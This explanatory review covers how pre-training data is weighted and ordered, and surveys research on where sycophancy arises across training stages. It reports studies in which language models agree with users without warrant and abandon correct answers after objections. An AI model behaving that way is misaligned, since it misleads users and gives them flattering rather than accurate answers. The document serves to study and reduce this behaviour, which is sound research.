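# Ordering and weighting pre-training data to reduce the influence of low-quality and sycophantic sources

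## How pre-training text is ordered and weighted

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers collect a corpus, mostly from the web, and adjust the program's parameters until its predictions fit that corpus well. They also decide how much of each kind of text to include and when in training it appears. Most work on these decisions aims to improve capability, measured by scores in maths, code and general knowledge. But the same decisions might also reduce the influence of text that developers distrust, such as spam, abuse, careless answers, or writing that teaches sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user where the evidence does not warrant it). Developers could then keep such text in the corpus instead of deleting it, though whether this works is mostly a question for experiments with training runs.

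### From text to parameters

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. For example, if "you're absolutely" is followed by "right", a model that gave "right" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, whether or not the person addressed *was* right. Training on text full of unearned agreement therefore makes unearned agreement more probable, at least in similar contexts, which is the basic reason to care where the text comes from.

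During training, a model's parameters are updated once per batch of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data, code and intermediate checkpoints are public, which makes it a convenient example. Its 7-billion-parameter model trained on batches of 4 million tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose for 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and then fell to a tenth of that by the end of 5.93 trillion tokens. Late text therefore produced smaller updates than early text, which is one reason to suspect that order matters.

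That long first stage is pre-training. Next came mid-training, a short stage on a smaller, selected mix (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3), and then another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to get the model used to long documents. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, places mid-training between general pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. A second survey, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), adds that developers commonly bring in their high-quality data while the learning rate is falling fast. These stages produce the base model. About 6% of Olmo 3's mid-training mix was instruction data, in which an assistant does what a user asks, so even the base model was not trained only on web text.

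Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and changes the training objective. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the objective at each stage for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Mid-training keeps the next-token loss, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) computes that loss only on the assistant's tokens. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

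### The sampling rule

A simple formula covers most of what developers do with the mix. At training step t, the chance of drawing a document x is

p_t(x) = Σ_k w_k(t) · D_k(x)

where k runs over the sources, D_k is the distribution of documents within source k, and w_k(t) is the source weight at step t. The weights at any step add up to one.

For *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of English-French models, the developers drew each training sequence from one of several datasets with preset probabilities, which they changed from phase to phase. Web text made up 70–80% of the early phases and less of the later ones. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for maths and search, describes smaller shifts, with "knowledge" data rising from 10.5% to 14.2% over three mid-training stages. OpenAI had already departed from natural proportions when training GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the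 paper that introduced the model, reports that training went through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, less than once, but repeated most of the smaller sources two or three times. Those weights stayed constant over the run. *Aioli* (2024), a paper on choosing weights automatically, calls mixtures like this "static" and uses "dynamic" for weights that change.

The formula separates a source's total exposure from its place in the order. Total exposure is the sum of w_k(t) over all steps, times the number of tokens in a batch. The source's place in the order is the shape of w_k(t) over the run, and very different shapes can have the same sum. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) fixes the sum in its experiments and varies the shape. If 10% of the training tokens are special text, for example, they can fill the last tenth of the run or make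 up half of the last fifth.

The loss on source k can be multiplied by a weight a_k, which is separate from the sampling rule. The average update at step t is then the sum over sources of w_k(t) · a_k times the average gradient on that source. Because this average depends only on the product of the two weights, sampling a source a fifth as often pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction as multiplying its loss by a fifth. With a low a_k, however, the model still trains weakly on every document, and the developers still pay for the computation. Ordinary pre-training sets a_k to one for every source, whereas SFT gives the user's tokens a loss weight of zero.

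### Five operations on a forum

In a hypothetical training run of one trillion tokens, 100 billion come from a discussion forum. By default, the developers shuffle all the text together, so the forum makes up about 10% of every batch. They have doubts about the forum because it contains both good explanations and threads where people mostly flatter each other.

They could filter the corpus, removing documents from it. They could demote the forum, reducing its influence without removing it, by changing its weight, its place in the training order or its multiplier in the loss. They could upsample better text, showing it to the model more often than its natural share so that it outweighs the forum. They could also label each forum document with a marker at the start, leaving the rest unchanged, or use another model to rewrite the posts as different text, such as quiz questions.

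| Operation | Forum tokens in the run | Where they fall | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 billion | Throughout | Nothing |
| Filter out the worse half | 50 billion | Throughout | Amount, and which posts remain |
| Demote: cut the weight from 10% to 2% | 20 billion | Throughout | Amount |
| Demote: 20% of the first half, then none | 100 billion | First half only | Order |
| Demote: count the loss at one fifth | 100 billion | Throughout | Weight in the loss |
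| Upsample: show 50 billion tokens of textbooks three times | About 89 billion | Throughout | Amount |
| Label every post | 100 billion | Throughout | The context of each post |
| Rewrite all posts as 40 billion tokens of quizzes | None in original form | Throughout | Content and amount |

Early placement is the only option that changes just the order. A fifth of the first 500 billion tokens is 100 billion, so the other sources supply 400 billion tokens in the first half and 500 billion in the second, for the same total of 900 billion as before.

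When developers change the amount of one source, they must also change the amount of other sources or the length of the run. Cutting the forum from 100 billion tokens to 20 billion leaves 80 billion to replace. If the developers replace them with textbooks and the resulting model flatters less, the textbooks may be the cause. If they shorten the run instead, the model gets less training. The figures in the upsampling row are based on all the other sources shrinking in proportion to make room. If the developers lengthened the run to 1.1 trillion tokens instead, the forum would keep its full 100 billion and only its share would fall, to about 9%.

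Labelling is unusual because it barely changes the amount or order of the text. If the average post has 200 tokens, there are 500 million posts, and adding a one-token marker to each lengthens the run by 0.05%. The model learns which text tends to follow the marker, and the developers hope it will show the forum's habits only after the marker.

Real recipes combine these operations. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) used upsampling, rewriting and filtering together. It repeated the best tiers of web text and some machine-rephrased text over several passes, and set the large medium tier to zero passes. Ettinger and colleagues repeated 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages about four and a half times each, which made 152 billion tokens in the final mix. They also did something close to the last row of the table when they picked out academically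 relevant Reddit forums, used GPT-4o mini to rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions, and gave the result 5.9% of the mid-training mix.

### How sources get their scores

These methods all require developers to identify doubtful text first. The approach that needs the least computation is a list of domains, such as the one Ettinger and colleagues used to remove spam and adult sites. Developers can also train a classifier to distinguish chosen good examples from ordinary web pages, then use it to give every document a quality score. A third option is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token under a reference model. Low perplexity means the text is predictable, and developers often discard text whose perplexity is too high. They can also ask a language model for ratings. For *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents on 14 criteria,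 at a cost of $13,858. They then trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to imitate the ratings and ran it over 447 billion tokens.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared methods of judging text quality. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the text each method selected, then averaged their scores on 22 benchmark tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Rule-based cleaning alone gave a score of 27.5. Choosing pages by PageRank, a measure of how pages link to one another, lowered the score to 26.1. A language-model rater raised it to 28.6, perplexity to 29.0 and a simple classifier to 30.2. The researchers also found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for picking training data.

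"Quality" here means usefulness for benchmarks, and it's not obvious how such a score affects sycophancy. The good examples used to train Olmo 3's classifier included two collections of chatbot conversations. If those chats contain flattery, they won't train the classifier to score a page lower for it. Peng and colleagues use 14 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality and sensitivity, but none covers unwarranted agreement. Their check against human raters found over 95% agreement, but it used only 20 documents from two groups chosen to differ clearly in quality, so it is weak evidence about borderline text. Scores like these also exclude some writers more than others, which is a separate problem.

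### Curriculum learning and the shuffled default

The idea that order might matter is older than large language models. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, drew on animal training and schooling, where teachers start with easy material, and gave the idea a formal definition. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples the model should finally learn from. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, training uses

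Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z)

with weights W between 0 and 1. The sequence is a curriculum if no example's weight W ever falls, the variety of examples (the entropy of Q) keeps growing, and all weights reach 1 at the end. This is the sampling rule again, with weights on single examples instead of sources.

Their definition is stricter than current usage, in which "curriculum" means any rule that makes the order or mix depend on how far training has gone. Training on the forum first and then dropping it doesn't meet their definition, because the forum's weight falls. Mid-training doesn't meet it either, because it typically narrows the mix at the end of training.

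For language, they trained a small network to score the last word of five-word snippets from Wikipedia. The first pass used only snippets made up of the 5,000 most common words, and each later pass added 5,000 more words, up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. The difference was statistically significant but small. If the logarithms are natural, the typical rank improved from about 17 to about 16. The early passes also left out every snippet containing a rarer word, which gave common words extra exposure, so the experiment didn't test order alone.

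A second experiment had a better control. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to classify shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to general rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Because this curriculum network had seen more examples overall, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, which still did significantly worse than the curriculum network.

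Large models train on shuffled text by default, as Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Random Sampling*. This is partly because a random batch is a small, fair sample of the whole corpus, so each training step, on average, moves the model towards lower loss on the corpus as a whole. A long stretch of text from one source pulls the model towards that source, and it can lose some of what it learned from earlier text. Shuffling is also convenient because nobody has to define difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues point out that new data is hard to add to a sorted set without sorting it all again.

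### What a fair test has to hold fixed

Zhang and colleagues also show how easily a test of data order can become a test of how much text of each difficulty is used. In one setup, they compared a fixed set of 10 billion tokens sorted by difficulty with a shuffled version of the same set, which isolates the effect of order. In another, they drew from a larger pool divided into ten difficulty groups. The formula for one of their schedules takes about 26% of the tokens from the easiest group and about 0.3% from the hardest, which is close to filtering out the hardest text.

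Comparisons of data orders can mislead even when the set of texts is fixed. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which used The Pile, a public corpus pooled from many sources, acknowledges that sorting by linguistic difficulty also sorted the texts by source, because some sources are consistently harder than others. Any effect could come from the difficulty, the order of the sources, or both. Comparisons also need to account for the learning-rate schedule, because changing it can reverse which data order performs better.

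Two random shuffles of the same text produce slightly different models. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluation, treats this "data order noise" as a separate quantity. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for five models of 300 million parameters, each trained on 200 million tokens with only the shuffle changed. Their final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.007. At that scale, a gap of 0.01 between one sorted run and one shuffled run is not evidence that order made a difference. Larger runs may be steadier, but few people can afford to repeat them to find out. A fair test of whether order changes the model therefore needs repeated runs, with the same total text in each.

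## Where sycophancy enters training

Developers who want to demote the text that teaches sycophancy first have to find it. This is harder than finding spam, where a list of domains can identify much of the problem text. Researchers don't yet agree on which stage of training produces sycophancy, let alone which documents do.

### Human preferences or earlier text

The most common explanation for sycophancy is post-training, where people or automated judges choose between pairs of answers. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that human raters often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, so a model trained on such choices could learn to agree with users.

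Early results conflict on whether sycophancy appears before instruction tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues (2022) found large pretrained models already agreed with opinions users stated, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed that agreement. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM from 62 billion parameters up, and instruction tuning increased it. But when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of the Perez opinion tests on OpenAI's models, the base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

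Models might also learn flattery from web text, which would make demoting such text a natural remedy. The survey *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Malmqvist, 2024) lists the prevalence of flattery in online text among the causes of sycophancy, but it does not measure the effect, so this is still a hypothesis.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested the human-preference explanation more directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They took three public datasets in which people chose between answers, and had a language model grade how much each answer validated the user. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was more validating than the alternative in 35.5% of cases and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community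 Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries.

The preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right. But where users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some preference data therefore reward unwarranted agreement, and training could amplify even a small reward. But human raters don't seem to want flattery in every case, so the earlier stages of training are worth examining too.

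### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. In deference, a model moves towards an answer that someone has stated. For example, when a user writes "I think the answer is B" above a question, the model becomes more likely to answer B. In capitulation, the model abandons an answer it has already given after the user objects.

Either behaviour can be correct, since abandoning C may be an improvement if C was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. A grader applying this definition has to judge the user's claim as well as the model's answer. Many benchmarks avoid this by using questions with known answers and counting only switches from right to wrong.

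Some deference also helps a model predict text. When a document reports a specialist's answer, the rest of the document will often treat that answer as true, so a model that gives weight to the specialist should have a lower loss. Yao and colleagues found something like this in the base models they tested. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence that named one option, varying who was speaking and how confidently. A professor's claim moved the base models more than a claim by a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers then picked ten comparisons between sentences and checked them in each base model and its released descendant on four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same sentence had the stronger effect before and after post-training.

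The source's credibility accounted for only part of the effect. A user insisting on an answer moved the models more than a professor stating one, and mentioning an option without saying it was right had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. Some deference is still useful, because without it a model couldn't use a doctor's diagnosis or a corrected figure in the prompt. Developers would want models to respond to good evidence but not to insistence, though models may well learn both behaviors from the same documents.

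### An answer's lead and a claim's push

Most studies report how often a model changes its answer, which depends on two quantities that Yao and colleagues separate. The lead (they call it the gap) is the log probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. The push is how much the user's claim reduces the lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

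Suppose the right answer is C and a user suggests B. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C before the claim | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Probability of B before the claim | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Lead of C over B | 0.92 | 4.57 |
| Push of the user's claim | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Lead after the claim | −0.58 | 1.57 |
| Final answer | B | C |

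The claim affects the post-trained model twice as much as the base model, but only the base model changes its answer. Post-training therefore appears to reduce sycophancy if researchers count changed answers, but to double it if they measure the claim's effect.

Yao and colleagues found something similar in real models. They followed 13 checkpoints from five lineages (a lineage is a base model and the models trained from it). Post-training increased the lead of the model's answer over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. When a claim appeared above the question, the post-trained models with the larger leads changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though the claim pushed them at least as strongly.

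The pattern reversed in conversation. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions by lead into fifths, from least to most certain. Base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in every fifth, except Qwen2.5's in its two least certain fifths. The released models abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference comes from pre-training and capitulation from post-training.

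The second half of that conclusion is based on three base models, because the base version of OLMo 2 stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. It also depends on the wording of the objection. When the user's second message was "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, Llama 3.1's base model switched about half the time, regardless of how certain it had been. This is also capitulation, but in this case the user had given the model a specific answer to defer to.

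Prompt format can also distort comparisons between base models and assistants. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so hints could change few correct answers to wrong ones, and post-training seemed to add sycophancy. In plain text, which both kinds of model can process, the base models often followed the hints, and post-training significantly reduced how often they were followed in four of the six pairs.

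### Scores from base model to assistant

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of training stages on standard benchmarks. It uses three models with public checkpoints and post-training data: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which is an open post-training recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Of its benchmarks, SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question after the user argues against it. The Perez test measures how often a model agrees with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT uses a language model to judge open-ended advice for behaviours such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise.

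| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
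| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues argue from this that pre-training and SFT are mainly responsible for sycophancy, and that developers should start mitigation at those stages.

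The table supports the negative half of this claim better than the positive half. "Pre-training and SFT" covers two different patterns. On SycEval, scores were highest in the base models and lower after SFT, while on ELEPHANT, SFT raised scores by 27 to 35 points. SmolLM3's SycEval score also moved in both directions, falling from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after mid-training, then rising to 53.4% after SFT. Some of the ELEPHANT increase at SFT could come from the prompt format, because the researchers gave base models a plain question-and-answer prompt and later checkpoints a chat template.

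Human preferences could also influence a model before its own preference training. Other companies' assistants wrote much of the SFT data in these recipes, and those assistants had already gone through preference training. If they flattered users, a model trained on their answers could learn to do the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Olmo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer to a general-knowledge question after short objections such as "That's wrong! Try again." The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues measured a rise from 60.5% to 63.8% at the same stage.

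The tests differ enough to explain much of this. SycEval's objections escalate from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, and the model already gave way to them most of the time before DPO. Blank and colleagues used bare objections, which the SFT model usually resisted, so capitulation had more room to rise. For Tülu 3, capitulation fell between SFT and DPO in both studies, and Yao and colleagues also found that the SFT checkpoint capitulated most in that lineage. On this evidence, I would be wary of any general statement about how preference training affects sycophancy, because sycophancy moved in different directions at the same stage of two open recipes.

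The final reinforcement-learning stage also matters in some tests. Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 with the same models after reinforcement learning, and hints had a stronger effect after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons. The rewards at that stage are automatic, so a direct reward for pleasing people is an unlikely cause.

### The jump in Olmo 3's mid-training

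Benchmarks run only at the end of each training stage can't show when a behaviour appeared within a stage. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pre-training. The test begins with a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite opinion, challenges the verdict without giving another, or adds a neutral sentence. Finally, the model gives a second verdict.

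Capitulation here is the probability of abandoning the first verdict after the opposing opinion, minus the probability of abandoning it after the neutral sentence. The subtraction is necessary because models also change verdicts for no apparent reason. At the end of Olmo 3's first pre-training stage, the 7-billion-parameter model abandoned the first verdict 46% of the time after the neutral sentence, close to the 50% expected from a model that ignored that verdict completely.

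Olmo 3's capitulation score rose from 0.24 at that point to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training. The developers brought in a substantial amount of instruction data during mid-training, so that data is the best candidate so far for a source to demote.

Other lineages show different patterns. In Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters from the Swiss AI Initiative, capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 through pre-training with no lasting trend. It was 0.10 in the base model and rose to 0.27 at SFT. The Apertus pre-training mix also contained instruction-style sources, so their presence alone doesn't produce the jump. K2-Horizon, with 3.7 billion parameters, already yielded to users at its first public checkpoint and showed no sustained trend over the next 52.

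The change in Olmo 3 coincided with a new data mix. Instruction data made up only about 6% of that mix, and the rest of the text and the learning rate changed at the same time. Huang and Cai say they can locate such changes in training but do not isolate their cause.

The details suggest that the model may have learned how conversations work. Deference in the two-turn conversation rose along with capitulation, but deference to an opinion in a single message stayed near its earlier level. A general increase in willingness to believe users should have raised both kinds of deference. The breakdown of the capitulation score also supports this interpretation. Huang and Cai define capitulation as deference plus the amount by which the user's opinion weakens the effect of the first verdict. The finished Olmo 3 base model had a capitulation score of 0.54 and a deference score of 0.42, which leaves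 0.12 for the weakened effect. Most of the base model's measured capitulation is therefore movement towards the user's stated verdict, which Yao and colleagues also found in base models.

Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence that sycophantic examples aren't necessary. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint towards an answer. In chat format, the model then followed misleading hints at least as often as Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 coding examples had about the same effect. But the models trained on these small sets answered fewer questions correctly without a hint (48–54%, against 73% for the full SFT model), so their answers may have been easier to change.

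In another test, the researchers placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, without changing the base model's parameters. Its rate of following hints rose from 22% to 69% on questions where a post-trained model had yielded to the hint. When they presented the same eight texts as question-and-answer pairs without chat roles, on a separate set of questions, the hints had no more effect than when nothing preceded the question.

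If ordinary helpful dialogue is enough to bring out the behaviour, removing flattering forum threads might do little, and developers would need to demote text they want for other reasons. However, the experiment covers only hints in multiple-choice questions, and Gupta and colleagues found that the parts of the model involved play only a modest role in sycophancy in free-form answers. Sycophancy in those answers, such as praise for a bad business plan, could still have a more specific source.

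Huang and Cai also found that how much a model yields on average is a poor guide to which questions it yields on. For each lineage, they measured how well a checkpoint's responses to pressure on 240 questions predicted those of the released model, after accounting for answers that changed without pressure. A score of 0 means the checkpoint's pattern added nothing to the prediction, and 1 is the score of the released model itself. The median for base models was 0.03. For six released models from the Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 families, the DPO checkpoint on the same training route scored 0.85–0.98 when the pressure was a stated opinion. Even if developers lowered average yielding through pre-training, post-training would still largely determine the questions on which a user could talk the model out of its answer.

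### A direction for sycophancy

Researchers can also look for sycophancy in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token. If activations during sycophantic answers differ consistently from those during other answers, the average difference gives a direction. Adding a positive multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes, called steering, should make its answers more sycophantic.

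Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted activation directions for four traits, including sycophancy, at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3's pre-training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had the model continue a story about a character described as having the trait. They averaged the activations over coherent continuations that showed the trait, then subtracted the average for a character with the opposite trait. Usable directions first appeared at about 0.22% of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion tokens, though the onset varied by trait. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant.

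A sycophancy direction that appears early in training means that the model could already represent a sycophantic character, but not that it behaved like one without prompting. The direction also kept changing during pre-training, and its earliest versions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction.

The strength of a direction can fall while sycophantic behaviour increases. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering towards sycophancy had less effect on Olmo 3 after DPO, the stage at which Blank and colleagues saw the model's capitulation more than double.

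A model that can portray flattery after only 13 billion tokens of ordinary text has probably seen it in many places, since novels, forums and product reviews all contain it. Demotion therefore seems unlikely to prevent the representation from forming, because developers would have to remove far more than one bad source. It might still affect how readily the assistant uses the representation.

### Scoring datasets by their activations

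Yang and colleagues used a similar direction to search for sycophantic training data. They extracted it from 450 pairs of answers to opinion questions, where one answer agreed with the user and the other didn't. They then ran samples of training text through the model and computed

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v

where ā(x) is the average activation over document x, μ is the average over all the sampled training data for that model, and v is the sycophancy direction with length one. A positive score means that the document lies further along the direction than the average training text.

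For Olmo 3, the mean score was −0.077 for pre-training text, −0.021 for mid-training text, +0.052 for SFT data and +0.066 for preference data. SFT used about 17 times as many examples as preference training, so Yang and colleagues argue that it exposed the model to more sycophancy overall. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

This list may not identify the sources a developer would want to find, because a dataset that activates the direction has not been shown to cause the behaviour. Yang and colleagues say their scores are not causally definitive. High-scoring datasets often involved personas, named individuals and words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring ones were drier and more factual. The score may partly measure a warm, personal style, so a thank-you letter could score highly without teaching a model to accept a false claim.

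The steering check was also weak for one of the three models. On 20 test prompts, steering each model along its own direction raised a judge's sycophancy rating by 26.5 points out of 100 for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3, the rating rose by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 3.4, although steering the other way lowered it by 11 points.

The low scores for pre-training text don't rule it out as a source either. The researchers subtracted one average for all of a model's data, so if chat text in general lies further along the direction than plain text, that difference remains in the scores. They also scored about 4,000 pieces of Olmo 3's pre-training text. If one in 4,000 documents is of a certain kind, more than a third of random samples that size would include none of them. But one part in 4,000 of 5.93 trillion tokens is about 1.5 billion tokens, plenty for a model to learn from.

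### What retraining has tested

To find out whether some text causes sycophancy, researchers have to change the text and train again. Blank and colleagues did this for preference data. In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one on their test. Training on these pairs gave a capitulation rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 12% for the SFT checkpoint.

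Only the labels differed between those two runs, so the result is strong evidence that the pairs can cause capitulation. Yet the pairs contained no visible examples of capitulation. Longer conversations made up only 4% of the whole preference dataset. A search found 11 examples in which a user made a factual correction, and none had a sycophantic response. Preferred answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%).

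Blank and colleagues then tried to remove the examples responsible. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matched the change in the model's activations during DPO, and filtered out as many as 60,000 of roughly 260,000. Filtering barely changed sycophancy, but changing which models wrote the answers reduced it. Random subsets of the large-and-small-model pairs produced the full effect once they reached about 75,000 pairs. The influence seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so a classifier for flattering documents would miss it.

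It is unknown whether pre-training text behaves the same way. Unlike DPO, next-token training has no rejected answer to compare with. When Blank and colleagues trained on the preferred answers alone, with the ordinary SFT loss, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO. Thinly spread signals may therefore matter less in pre-training, and identifiable sources could account for more of the sycophancy.

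None of these studies retrained a model with sycophantic pre-training text removed, demoted or added. Blank and colleagues intervened in preference training, and Gupta and colleagues added generic examples to a finished base model. Huang and Cai list one other study that might come closer, the anonymous *Learning to be fooled* (2026). It followed OLMo 2 through pre-training and found that the model began to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens. Huang and Cai mention its "intervention arms" but don't specify what the interventions changed, so it can't count as evidence for demoting sycophantic text.

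The missing experiment looks feasible. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes editing Olmo 3's mid-training text and then training on 10 billion tokens to study what triggers reasoning. Researchers could start from the same point, just before capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59, and train on three versions of the mix. One would keep the instruction data, another would replace it with an equal amount of other text, and a third would edit it so the assistant keeps correct answers when users object and changes wrong ones. If capitulation rose equally in all three, the instruction data would not be the source. If it rose only in the first two, the edited conversations would have prevented it, and developers could counteract the behaviour without finding every document that teaches it.

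## Sorting text by difficulty or quality

Developers can weaken the influence of flattering text by moving it to a different point in pre-training only if the order of the text affects the finished model. Many experiments have tested whether it does by sorting text, usually from easy to hard, and comparing the resulting model with one trained on randomly shuffled text. They measure capability, through questions on grammar, common sense and general knowledge, but none measures values or sycophancy.

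### Scoring difficulty

Researchers have no agreed measure of how hard a text is for a language model. Zhang and colleagues started with 15 candidate measures and kept six that take little compute and are mostly unrelated.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Compression ratio | How far the text can shrink without losing information, which reflects how repetitive it is |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | How varied the vocabulary is, with little effect from the text's length |
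| Flesch Reading Ease | How readable the text is, based on the length of its sentences and words |
| Fertility | The average number of tokens per word |
| Number of tokens | Length |
| Perplexity | How unpredictable the text is to a reference model |

Scoring 10 billion tokens took less than half an hour and cost under two dollars for each metric. Training the smallest model on the same amount of text took about 84 GPU-hours, so sorting adds very little to the cost of training.

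These metrics can produce very different orders. The six documents below are invented, and the last two columns give their ranks from easiest (1) to hardest (6).

| Document | Words | Tokens | Tokens per word | Rank by length | Rank by fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering forum reply | 100 | 120 | 1.20 | 1 | 2 |
| Chemistry abstract | 150 | 300 | 2.00 | 2 | 5 |
| Spam page of drug names | 200 | 500 | 2.50 | 3 | 6 |
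| News report | 500 | 650 | 1.30 | 4 | 3 |
| Children's story | 900 | 990 | 1.10 | 5 | 1 |
| Contract | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.50 | 6 | 4 |

The children's story comes fifth in one order and first in the other. Spearman's rank correlation, which Zhang and colleagues used to choose their metrics, compares two orders on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical):

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a document's two ranks and n is the number of documents. Here the squared differences add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/210 = −0.14. The two metrics are almost unrelated, yet someone could reasonably call either of them "difficulty".

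Neither order would help a developer demote doubtful text. The flattering reply comes near the start in both orders because it is short and uses common words, whether or not the praise was earned. The spam page comes third or last. The contract contains 54% of all the tokens, so if the text were sorted by length, the model would train on nothing else for the second half of training.

### From scores to schedules

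The simplest schedule is strict sorting, where the model reads a fixed set of text once from the lowest score to the highest. A pacing rule is looser. For their tests with a larger pool, Zhang and colleagues numbered the ten difficulty groups from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest) and sampled at random within each group before moving to the next. If T is the total number of training tokens, the number drawn from group i is

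- linear pacing: t_i = T/10
- quadratic pacing: t_i = T · (i + 1)²/385
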